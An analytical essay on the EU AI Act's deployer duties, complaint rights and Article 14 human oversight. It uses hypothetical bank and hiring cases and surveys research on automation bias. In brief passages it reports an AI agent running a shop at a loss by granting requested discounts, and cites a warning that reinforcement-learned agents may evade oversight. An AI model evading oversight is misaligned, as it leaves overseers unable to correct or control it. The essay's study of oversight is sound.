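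The right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026, but there are few grounds for complaint yet. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, authorities can so far enforce only the rules already in force, which include the transparency duties. A customer can therefore complain now if the bank's chatbot is presented as human, but must wait until December 2027 to complain about a missing impact assessment.

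The authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not oblige the authority to rule on the complainant's case. Mir describes the complaint as a means of controlling AI systems rather than protecting the person who complains. Elena's complaint might lead the authority to inspect the bank, but she might still not get her loan. The complaint does not replace her other remedies, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* page confirms.

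Elena could also approach her country's equality body. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation the Act requires, through the market surveillance authority, if they need it for their work. The equality body might therefore be able to read the bank's impact assessment, which Elena cannot demand herself.

### What Elena gets after the refusal

By the time Elena applied, the bank should have carried out its impact assessment and sent the results to the authority. It should also have assigned someone to oversee the system, checked its input data, and arranged to monitor the system and keep the logs. The bank should also have told her that it uses the system.

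| What Elena may want | What the AI Act gives her |
| --- | --- |
| To know that AI helped to assess her | A notice from the bank |
| To know how the score affected the refusal | An explanation, unless other EU law already entitles her to one |
| To see the model or the bank's impact assessment | Nothing |
| To correct a false entry about a missed payment | Nothing; data protection law applies |
| A new decision by a person | Nothing |
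| The loan, or compensation | Nothing |
| An investigation | A complaint, which the authority must take into account |

Under the AI Act, the bank can explain the refusal fully and leave it unchanged, but data protection and consumer credit law may entitle Elena to have a person review it. The explanation is still useful if it reveals a mistake. If the missed payment recorded against her in May belonged to another customer with the same name, she can have the entry corrected and apply again.

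### Whether the duties add anything to administrative law

If a town instead refused Elena housing benefit, she would already have procedural rights. Public authorities across the EU generally have to give reasons for their decisions, and people can challenge those decisions in court. Mir is more optimistic than Kastanas and Pavlidis about what the Act adds to these rights.

Mir, an administrative lawyer at Pompeu Fabra University, concedes that the Act disappoints at first. It has no chapter on public administration and does not settle when an authority needs a specific legal basis to automate decisions, or whether it may use AI where the law gives it discretion. Mir still considers it a remarkable step forward. The Act's duties apply even when a person makes the final decision, which matters because officials tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. They also cover practical actions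 that involve no formal decision, such as not sending an ambulance. Lawyers can argue for years about whether such an action counts as a decision, but most of a deployer's duties apply either way.

Mir also connects Article 86 with the existing duty to give reasons. When a town uses AI to refuse a benefit, it would have to include the system's role in its written reasons, whether or not the claimant asks. Mir infers that authorities must buy systems they can explain, which would prevent or at least limit the use of opaque ones.

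Kastanas and Pavlidis doubt that the Act secures this much. They find Article 86 insufficiently defined and note that the Act does not require full transparency about a model's inner workings. The Act also creates no new right of appeal and no dedicated procedure for challenging an algorithmic decision, so people still depend on national procedures of varying quality. But they regard the impact assessment as new, because authorities in many member states do not usually assess effects on rights in advance.

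How much Article 86 adds also depends on existing national law. According to Kastanas and Pavlidis, French law already requires authorities to tell people how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used, where that data came from, and what its parameters were, even if the algorithm only assisted. The Dutch Council of State has held that authorities must disclose the basic choices behind their automated systems on their own initiative. Article 86 may therefore give a claimant in France little new information, though it could add a good deal in countries without such rules.

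In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019 and ordered them to repay their allowances in full, often tens of thousands of euros. It disproportionately targeted parents with migrant backgrounds. Under the Act, a notice and an explanation might have shown parents that a risk score had singled them out, and an honest impact assessment might have identified the groups most at risk. But the administration would have written that assessment itself. Parents who learned the reason for the accusation would still have had to repay everything, because minor discrepancies led to severe sanctions without a proper review of each case. They needed a decision-maker or a court willing to correct that, and Articles 26, 27 and 86 do not provide one.

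Mir is therefore right that the Act adds duties that administrative law often lacked, most of which apply before the decision. But as Kastanas and Pavlidis argue, it adds little after a wrong decision has been made. Article 86 may even matter more for the bank's customers than for benefit claimants, because administrative law places no general duty on private companies to give reasons.

National legislators can fill some of the gaps. Article 26(3) preserves deployers' other duties under national law, and Mir reads this as allowing a state to impose stricter safeguards on its own authorities, such as more detailed explanations or a ban on fully automating certain decisions. This seems compatible with the Act's limits on national restrictions, since rules on how a state's own offices make decisions do not stop anyone from selling AI systems. *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*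 argues instead for harmonised standards on transparency and on people's ability to contest decisions, because current safeguards are fragmented. Common standards would help claimants in states that add no safeguards of their own, but a state can strengthen its own protections before such standards exist.

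## Human oversight: what the overseer must be able to do

A person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to understand, overrule and stop it. Article 14 requires the provider to build the means to do this into the system or to tell the deployer which measures to take. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign someone capable of using those means. Both duties begin in December 2027 for hiring systems.

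Suppose that in January 2028 the supermarket chain buys a newly released ranking program and lets it reject applicants by itself. The program scores applications during the day and emails the rejections at 6 p.m. The chain assigns Ines, a personnel manager, to oversee it.

### The five abilities

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. If the software company reduced the program's age gap to two points but could not remove it, Ines is supposed to deal with the remaining gap.

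Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable the overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in such a way that it halts in a safe state.

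The fourth ability applies at different moments. Ines might disregard a score while reading an application, override a rejection before 6 p.m., or reverse one the next morning by inviting the applicant after all. If a program let her change results only before the emails went out, she could do the first two but not the third.

The "safe state" is easy to overlook with software that only sends emails. If Ines stops the program halfway through a batch, it should not lose the remaining applications or mark them as rejected.

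The requirement on automation bias is weaker than the others because the overseer only has to be able to stay aware of the bias. A provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough, even if overseers who have read it still accept nearly every score.

### Who builds the means and who supplies the person

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. In the example, the provider and deployer might divide the work as follows.

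| Ability | What the software company supplies | What the chain supplies | How oversight can still fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand and monitor | Error rates for each age group; alerts for unusual results | Training and time | The screen shows only averages |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings; some applications shown without a score | Training | Ines clicks the warnings away |
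| Interpret the output | An explanation of the scale | Someone who knows the jobs | Ines takes a score of 80 for an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Disregard, override, reverse | A function for changing results | Authority to use it | Her superior wants a written justification for every change |
| Intervene and stop | A stop function that keeps unfinished applications | Someone on duty | The emails go out at 6 p.m. and Ines leaves at 5 |

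The weakest point is the handover between the two organisations. If the instructions say that "a trained person should review borderline cases", the company has identified a measure and the chain can assign Ines to carry it out. Both may appear to comply even if nobody has worked out whether she will get ten borderline cases a day or four hundred. The company doesn't know how many staff the chain has, and the chain may not know how many cases will be borderline.

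Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures, but does not allow it to drop those measures. If the instructions set a maximum of 200 reviews per person per day, the chain would probably breach its duty to follow them by giving Ines 2,000. A provider that wants its oversight measures to work should therefore put numbers in the instructions, but it also has a commercial reason not to, since a program that needs five overseers is harder to sell than one that needs one.

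The overseer's authority depends entirely on the deployer. A stop function is of little use to Ines if she expects to get in trouble for stopping recruitment the week before a store opens.

In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), Levitina argues that European law does not adequately address the quality of overseers and their place in the organisation. She wants deployers to set criteria for overseers' competence, knowledge and moral character, and to assess their performance continuously. Human reviewers can bring their own prejudices to a case, so she has good reason to want them assessed as well as the software. But moral character is hard for an employer to assess fairly. It would be easier to check how often Ines changes a result, and whether her changes favour some groups of applicants over others.

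### What "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open

The provider has to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Under paragraph 3, the measures must also match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This flexibility makes sense because a program that controls a gas network needs an emergency stop far more than one that produces a shortlist once a month.

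Article 14 does not specify how many cases one person may oversee, how quickly that person must be able to react, or how many wrong rejections they may miss before the oversight counts as ineffective. The provider decides these points first, and for hiring software no outsider has to check those decisions before the sale. However, the duty in paragraph 1 to make *effective* oversight possible is not qualified by proportionality. A provider can therefore probably use proportionality to choose between measures, but not to justify a set of measures that doesn't work.

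*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that checklists leave open which skills overseers need, how long they may work without a break, and how often to re-evaluate the arrangement. It suggests testing overseers directly, by having them monitor a system for a set time and counting what they detect. The software company could insert fifty wrong rejections into a test batch and see how many Ines finds. The result would be much better evidence than a certificate of attendance at a training course, although it would hold only for similar overseers with a similar workload.

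Official guidance is incomplete. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, but none appeared to have been published by early December. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued its own recommendations on human oversight for use until harmonised standards are ready.

### The draft standard

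The standard on human oversight has a new number, which makes older guidance confusing. In January 2026, the draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The drafters have since split it. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging and went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Human oversight has moved to prEN 18229-3.

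Germany's standards body, DIN, published that draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). There was no sign of a final version by early December. Nannini and colleagues report that the six drafts CEN-CENELEC is accelerating may go straight to publication after a positive vote, so the oversight standard could be published fairly quickly if it is among them.

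The draft addresses several questions that Article 14 leaves open. Its table of contents, on the DIN site, lists clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers and reviewing who is assigned to oversee. It separates testing for automation bias from awareness of it, and treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as three functions. The oversight measures are grouped into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. One clause covers cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, so the draft evidently doesn't assume that somebody will be watching every system.

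### A gate or a switch

People use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently to describe an overseer. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by what happens if the person does nothing. The same criterion separates a reserved decision from mere oversight.

A person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. Ines is a switch, but she would be a gate if each rejection took effect only after she clicked "approve".

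Baum and Laux argue that approving a machine's decision and having a limited time to veto it are different kinds of role for the person. An established scale of automation treats them as neighbouring levels, as if the machine merely had slightly more authority in the second case. The two can look the same in practice, since an overseer might read the same forty applications and agree with every rejection under either arrangement.

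If a process requires a manager's signature, no rejection can go through without it, even if the manager signs every one unread. An overseer who watches attentively and finds nothing wrong doesn't change the decision, but she has still done her job, because she would have caught a bad one.

Baum and Laux also distinguish three times when a person can correct a process. *Synchronous* oversight is the only kind that lets Ines change a particular decision before it takes effect. She can do this even if she reviews the whole day's batch at 5 p.m. In *asynchronous* oversight, she looks at last week's rejections and has the program adjusted, which helps future applicants. In *anticipatory* oversight, she sets limits before the program runs, such as a ban on rejecting anyone because of a gap in employment.

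One person can have several of these roles. If Ines must approve every interview invitation and can also cancel rejections, she is a gate for invitations and a switch for rejections. So it makes little sense to ask whether a system has "a human in the loop" without saying for which decision.

### Does Article 14 require a person to take each decision?

The wording of Article 14 suggests that a person does not have to approve every decision. Paragraph 4 requires that the overseer be able to override the system's output, which is different from having to approve it. The item on automation bias singles out systems that make recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which implies that the output of some other high-risk systems takes effect without such a decision. Paragraph 5 also requires two people to check certain biometric matches, which would be a strange addition if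 a person already had to decide in every case.

Article 14 contains no general rule that a human must approve an output before it takes effect, but it can still require approval where no weaker measure would make oversight effective. Suppose a program ranks emergency calls and wrongly puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue. Reversing the ranking an hour later would be too late to help the patient. If a dispatcher can't realistically notice the error in time, the provider may have to design the program so that somebody confirms each low ranking before it takes effect.

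Baum and Laux define human oversight as always the role of a switch, so a person who approves each decision is part of the process and does not oversee it merely by approving. This is a useful warning against treating approval as oversight, but it fits the Act less well. Article 14(4) expressly includes systems that advise human decision-makers, and a loan officer who disregards a bad recommendation is doing one of the things it lists. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, and they accept that one person can both approve decisions and oversee the process.

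### When a supervisor protects more than a signatory

If the program proposes 3,800 rejections and Ines has to sign each one, she will need about ten and a half hours at ten seconds each. In that time she could compare the scores by age for two hours and read fifty borderline applications for ten minutes each. She would then have a fair chance of discovering that older applicants score too low, which she would be unlikely to notice while signing rejections one by one. If she did discover it, she could stop the entire batch.

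The supervisor is less able to help an applicant whose problem is unusual. If the program misread one foreign certificate, that application is probably among the 3,750 that Ines never opened. A signatory who read every file would have a better chance of noticing, but at three minutes per file this would take 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Which approach protects applicants better therefore depends on how much time the chain will pay for. Signing can protect them better when there is plenty of time per case, but at ten seconds per case it adds little beyond a name on each rejection.

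A gate also protects applicants from rejection when the person who must approve it is absent or overworked, but it would not protect a family waiting for an official to approve an emergency housing payment. When delay causes the harm, it may be safer to let the system pay by default and give the official the power to intervene.

Supervising is also hard. Baum and Laux point out that someone who only watches has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. They also warn that supervisors can lose their independence. After months of seeing which applicants the program scores highly, Ines may start to judge applicants by the program's criteria, which would make her a poor judge of when to press the stop button, even though she still can.

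When one person has to be both gate and overseer, there are two suggested remedies. Somebody elsewhere in the organisation can review the overall pattern of decisions, or the system can show the overseer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A small employer may find the second easier, if the provider builds it in.

### AI agents and the limits of step-by-step review

Now suppose the chain replaces the ranking program with an AI agent that reads CVs, questions applicants by chat, books interviews and sends rejections. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, though it calls the Commission's views on regulating agents "only preliminary".

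Article 14 applies only to high-risk agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that a recruiting agent is high-risk but many others are not. It describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. Article 14 would not normally require an overseer for a shopkeeping agent like this, even if it lost a lot of money.

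Ines cannot realistically review every step the recruiting agent takes. If the agent takes twelve steps for each of 4,000 applicants, she would have 48,000 steps to review. At thirty seconds each, that would take her 400 hours, and the chain would have little reason to use an agent.

Periodic review takes less work but may come too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal seems reasonable, but together they cut a student off from supervision. The recruiting agent could do something similar by always booking the earliest free interview slot. A single 7:30 a.m. booking is not a mistake, but many parents of young children may have dropped out by the time Ines sees the pattern.

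Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. This criticism is strongest if oversight means watching an agent work, but it is less convincing given that Article 14 requires effective oversight and leaves the method fairly open.

### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer do much of the work before the agent starts. She specifies the rules and values that apply, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case to a person. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the limits for the next round. Ines might set these:

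- hold every rejection for 24 hours;
- hand over any applicant who asks for an adjustment because of a disability;
- offer every applicant at least one interview slot after 5 p.m.;
- pause all rejections if applicants over 55 reach the shortlist at less than 80% of the rate for younger ones.

This approach has some support in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, creates a risk that agents will evade oversight. A provider that instructs the agent to wait 24 hours before sending a rejection therefore has a weaker constraint than one that sets the email server to block rejections until then.

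Advance limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use and reverse its output "in any particular situation". Someone who sets the limits in January and doesn't look again until March can't do that. Baum and colleagues accept this and present advance limits as a complement to intervention. In the example, the 24-hour hold gives Ines a chance to cancel a particular rejection, and the pause signals when she should look.

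They match their proposal to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4), omitting awareness of automation bias. Automation bias could be a serious problem here because Ines will inspect the agent's work partly through the explanations it generates, and a fluent explanation may persuade her that a bad decision was sound.

Who has to set the limits is also unsettled. Baum and colleagues mostly assign the task to the deployer, but providers could supply default limits and the technical means to enforce them. Baum and colleagues leave open whether a deployer that writes its own limits might substantially modify the system and so take on a provider's duties. A provider could reduce that risk by describing in its original conformity assessment which limits deployers may change and how far.

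Baum and colleagues argue that if the agent harms an applicant in a way nobody foresaw, despite sensible limits, the person who set the limits still owes the applicant an account, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. Owing an account is different from deserving blame, and they don't claim that it settles who must pay compensation. Their theory covers only a single person who delegates work to an agent and excludes delegation by organisations, but under the Act the deployer of a high-risk system is usually an organisation. At the chain, the legal department may write the limits, the IT department may enter them and Ines may read the logs, so it is less clear who owes the account.

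The chain could produce a thick file of limits and inspection reports without controlling the agent any better. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and concede that their framework makes it easier to recognise but does not prevent it. An inspector could ask when Ines last changed a limit because of something she found in the logs. If she never has, either the first limits needed no correction or nobody is reading the logs.

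They also doubt that current agents meet their conditions, and recommend postponing high-risk uses until agents do. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes untraceably over time cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements. Article 14 makes no exception for systems that are too fast or too complicated to oversee. If the software company cannot make it possible to oversee its recruiting agent effectively, it will not be allowed to sell the agent for recruiting once the duties apply.

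## Whether human overseers catch the system's errors

Even if the supermarket chain gives Ines a stop button and the authority to press it, she can protect applicants only if she notices when the program is wrong. Researchers have studied people in similar positions, more often doctors than personnel managers, and mostly through experiments. Some overseers caught errors, but many let them through, and some replaced correct results with wrong ones.

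### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The experiment closest to Ines's job comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to.

The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. One group decided without AI. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men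 and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no preference for either gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one.

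Even when the AI's recommendation most strongly favored one applicant, the overseers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, too much reliance on it.

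People who often ignored the AI still absorbed its bias. Even a weak influence can reverse a preference if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose a manager chooses between a man and a woman a hundred times and, without the AI, picks the woman 52 times. If the AI switches only four of those choices to the man, the manager picks the woman 48 times and the man 52.

The reluctance also lowered repayments. Borrowers chosen with the generic AI's help repaid 110 points on average for a loan of 100, about the same as those chosen without AI, while the borrowers the AI recommended would have repaid 120. The true gap may be smaller, because the team had no separate data to test its models on.

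Adding up numbers is not much like working in a shop, and the professionals could check the AI's advice only against the same six facts it was grading. The experiment therefore applies better to a manager who approves scores from a summary screen than to one who reads the applications. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

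### Officials who trust advice they already agree with

Police officers can compare an AI's advice with their professional experience. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested what difference this makes in *Just Like I Thought*. In 2021, they gave 124 Dutch officers up to three short scenarios, such as the robbery of a cash machine. Each scenario came with a map and a mock AI's recommendation of where to intercept the suspects. Half of the possible recommendations matched what experienced officers would expect (robbers flee by the motorway) and half contradicted it. Some recommendations included a short explanation.

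On a scale from 1 to 7, the officers' average trust in unexplained advice was 5.26 when it matched professional judgement and 4.73 when it didn't. Explanations made no statistically significant difference. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it, although that link was only just statistically significant.

Selten and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It can help, because an officer who distrusts advice that contradicts experience will catch some errors that a more obedient colleague would miss. But an officer is unlikely to catch an error that reflects a prejudice the officer also holds. The program was trained on the decisions of managers who believed that people over 55 can't keep up on the shop floor. If Ines believes this too, older people's low scores will look right to her.

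Earlier Dutch experiments tested for selective trust using predictions about teachers. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert. When the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, the pattern did not appear. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would mean that selective trust can change.

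### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Medical experiments can measure errors more directly, because researchers often know the correct diagnosis. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a randomised experiment in which people read mammograms with suggestions from a computer, some of them deliberately wrong. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the most experienced.

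Another risk is that overseers lose the skill they need to check the machine. Heudel, Crochet and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of this "deskilling" among doctors that had appeared by August 2025, and found the evidence scarce but consistent. In one study they reviewed, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. After they had worked with AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Heudel and colleagues call this study a randomised trial, but it was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

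The same review cites pathology experiments in which more than 30% of participants, working under time pressure, abandoned a correct first diagnosis after an incorrect AI suggestion. It also cites a study of 27 breast radiologists in which wrong prompts increased false alarms by up to 12%. That may be the same mammography experiment, so the two reports may not be independent evidence.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. The AI may have prevented other errors, so it did not necessarily increase the total.

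Sometimes AI advice makes no measurable difference. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients and decided whether each needed a biopsy. They were right 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards, though five patients are too few to support a general conclusion. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 studies and found that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes do not.

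### What officials do with real scores

In 2022, before the Act was adopted, the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

Figures from European systems that have been put into use seem to support him. Until 2019, Poland's employment offices used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic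 score in about 95% of cases. In Catalonia, where RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend, officials reportedly departed from its estimate about 3% of the time.

These low rates do not prove that the officials deferred to the machine. If a score is right 97% of the time, an ideal overseer would change 3% of the results. A clerk who never reads the files would have the same override rate as one who reads every file and finds nothing wrong. A high override rate is not a sign of good oversight either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment constantly departed from the advice, and this did not improve their choices.

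An investigator can't tell whether overseers deferred to the system or agreed with it without knowing which scores were wrong, and this is hard to know with a system like VioGén. If the police protect a woman because of a high score and no attack follows, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers at an American child protection hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the details of the report and could look up the family's records. This is probably the best evidence that overseers can catch errors in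 real work, although it comes from one office and one type of fault.

### An example with 10,000 decisions

Whether review reduces errors depends on how many the reviewers correct and how many they add. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a system issues 10,000 decisions on housing benefit and gets 500 of them wrong. Officials review every decision, correct 150 of the wrong ones and miss the other 350. They also reverse 190 of the 9,500 that were right. After the review, 540 decisions are wrong, 40 more than before.

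An inspector who saw only that officials changed 340 decisions, an override rate of 3.4%, could not tell whether they had corrected errors or introduced them. The changes could have reduced the number of errors from 500 to 160, if all were corrections, or raised it to 840, if all were mistakes.

The officials in the example spoil only 2% of the correct decisions they see, but they see 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones. Their review therefore reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong decisions they catch is more than 19 times the share of correct ones they spoil. They would have to catch more than 38% of the errors, but they catch 30%.

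| What changes | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reviews the decisions | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| The review described above | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| Officials catch half of the errors | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| Officials spoil half as many correct decisions | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Officials review only the 1,000 most doubtful decisions | 75 | 15 | 440 |

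The last row assumes that half of the system's errors are among those 1,000 decisions and that the officials are no more skilled than before. They still catch 30% of the errors they see and spoil 2% of the correct decisions. The total falls because they see far fewer correct decisions and so spoil fewer. They would also have ten times as long for each case, so they might do better. But nobody would check the other 250 errors, which is a problem if the system assigns high confidence to wrong decisions about a particular group of claimants.

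Human review is less likely to help as a system becomes more accurate. If the system made only 100 errors, the same officials would correct 30 and introduce 198 new ones, leaving 268. If it made 1,000, they would correct 300 and introduce 180, leaving 880. An office that keeps the same review procedure while its software improves may therefore end up adding more errors than it removes, even if its officials are as good at the job as before.

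The count also gives every error the same weight. If the 150 corrections spared families an eviction and most of the 190 new errors were overpayments of €20, the town could reasonably prefer the review even with 540 errors. If officials mostly corrected errors for claimants who resembled them and added errors for the rest, the town should not accept the review even if the total fell.

### How an office could find out

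An inspector can easily check that the supermarket chain appointed and trained Ines. Bauer argues that these steps are poor evidence that she can detect a wrong result, because outsiders can't see that ability and it declines when the system is good and she has little to correct. Bauer runs a compliance firm, but the argument fits the evidence from colonoscopy.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect and the reverse. The benefits office could do this for a random sample of perhaps 300 claims. An official would decide each claim before seeing the system's result and again after seeing it. A second team would then examine the same claims thoroughly to establish the right answer.

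This takes time, and the second team can also be wrong. With an error rate of 5%, a sample of 300 would contain only about 15 system errors, so the office would need a larger sample. Planting known errors, as the software company could do to test Ines, would be faster but might overstate how many errors the officials catch if the planted ones became easy to recognise. Hiring decisions are harder to test than benefit decisions because nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, whereas the law usually determines whether a claimant is entitled to housing benefit.

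### Which conditions help

Giving overseers enough time has some of the better experimental support. The pathology participants abandoned correct diagnoses while working under time pressure, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks appeared to increase over-reliance. These experiments show that haste is harmful, but not how long a benefits official needs for each claim.

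*Independent information* probably matters at least as much. The hotline workers could compare the score with what a caller had reported, whereas the professionals in the hiring experiment had only the AI's own inputs. Ines would be better able to spot a wrong score if she read an application before seeing its score, but she would need more time. Earlier research on decision support also found that users over-relied on a system less when it gave them information rather than a recommendation.

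There is less direct evidence about authority. *Beyond Automation* argues that a clinician cannot meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. The interviews in Italy and Germany partly support the claim, since people who put their employer's interests first are unlikely to overrule a system their employer has just bought. But the hotline workers overrode wrong scores even though they had to ask a supervisor.

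Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked feedback, because they never learned whether their choices or the AI's had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases. This would probably help, but the experiment did not test it.

The Act relies on explanations in several places, but they have helped less than one might expect. They did not significantly change the Dutch officers' trust. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, explanations combining text and images made retired police officers trust the AI more without improving their decisions, which is arguably worse than giving no explanation.

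The evidence on warnings conflicts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to absorb an AI's bias. But in an experiment with chest X-rays, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The professionals warned that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate also still shifted towards its preferences. A general warning may be too vague to act on. With a more specific one, such as "Applicants with foreign certificates often score too low", Ines would at least know which files to open.

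This matters for the Act because Article 14 requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is enough and argue that the Act pays too little attention to causes in the system's design and the context of its use. The experiments mostly support their argument.

This evidence is too weak to predict how oversight will work in a particular office. Strong, Rogers and colleagues found 140 studies from 2015 to October 2025 for *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, but most concerned the interpretation of diagnostic tests, and researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. There is much less research on hiring, credit and benefits. Many experiments also last an hour or less and contain more errors than a real system would produce, so participants may well be more alert than someone who sees one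 wrong score a week at work.

The finding that human overseers often miss errors is fairly secure because it recurs across professions and types of task. The size of the effect and how much any single remedy would reduce it are much less certain.

### Oversight for accountability

One can still want a person in charge for reasons other than accuracy. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, write that human oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability but is no panacea for the risks of AI. If an official signs the refusal of housing benefit, the claimant knows whom to ask for reasons, and the town can't easily blame the software supplier. That may be worth something even if the review leaves 540 errors instead of 500.

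But a signature can also shift blame to somebody who had little control. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that writes up medical consultations, warns that clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully produce and spot omissions that the text does not reveal. Ines would be in a similar position if she had to answer for 3,800 rejections with only ten seconds to read each one. It would be fair to hold her accountable for a wrong rejection only if she had a realistic chance of noticing it, so accountability depends on much the same conditions as accuracy.

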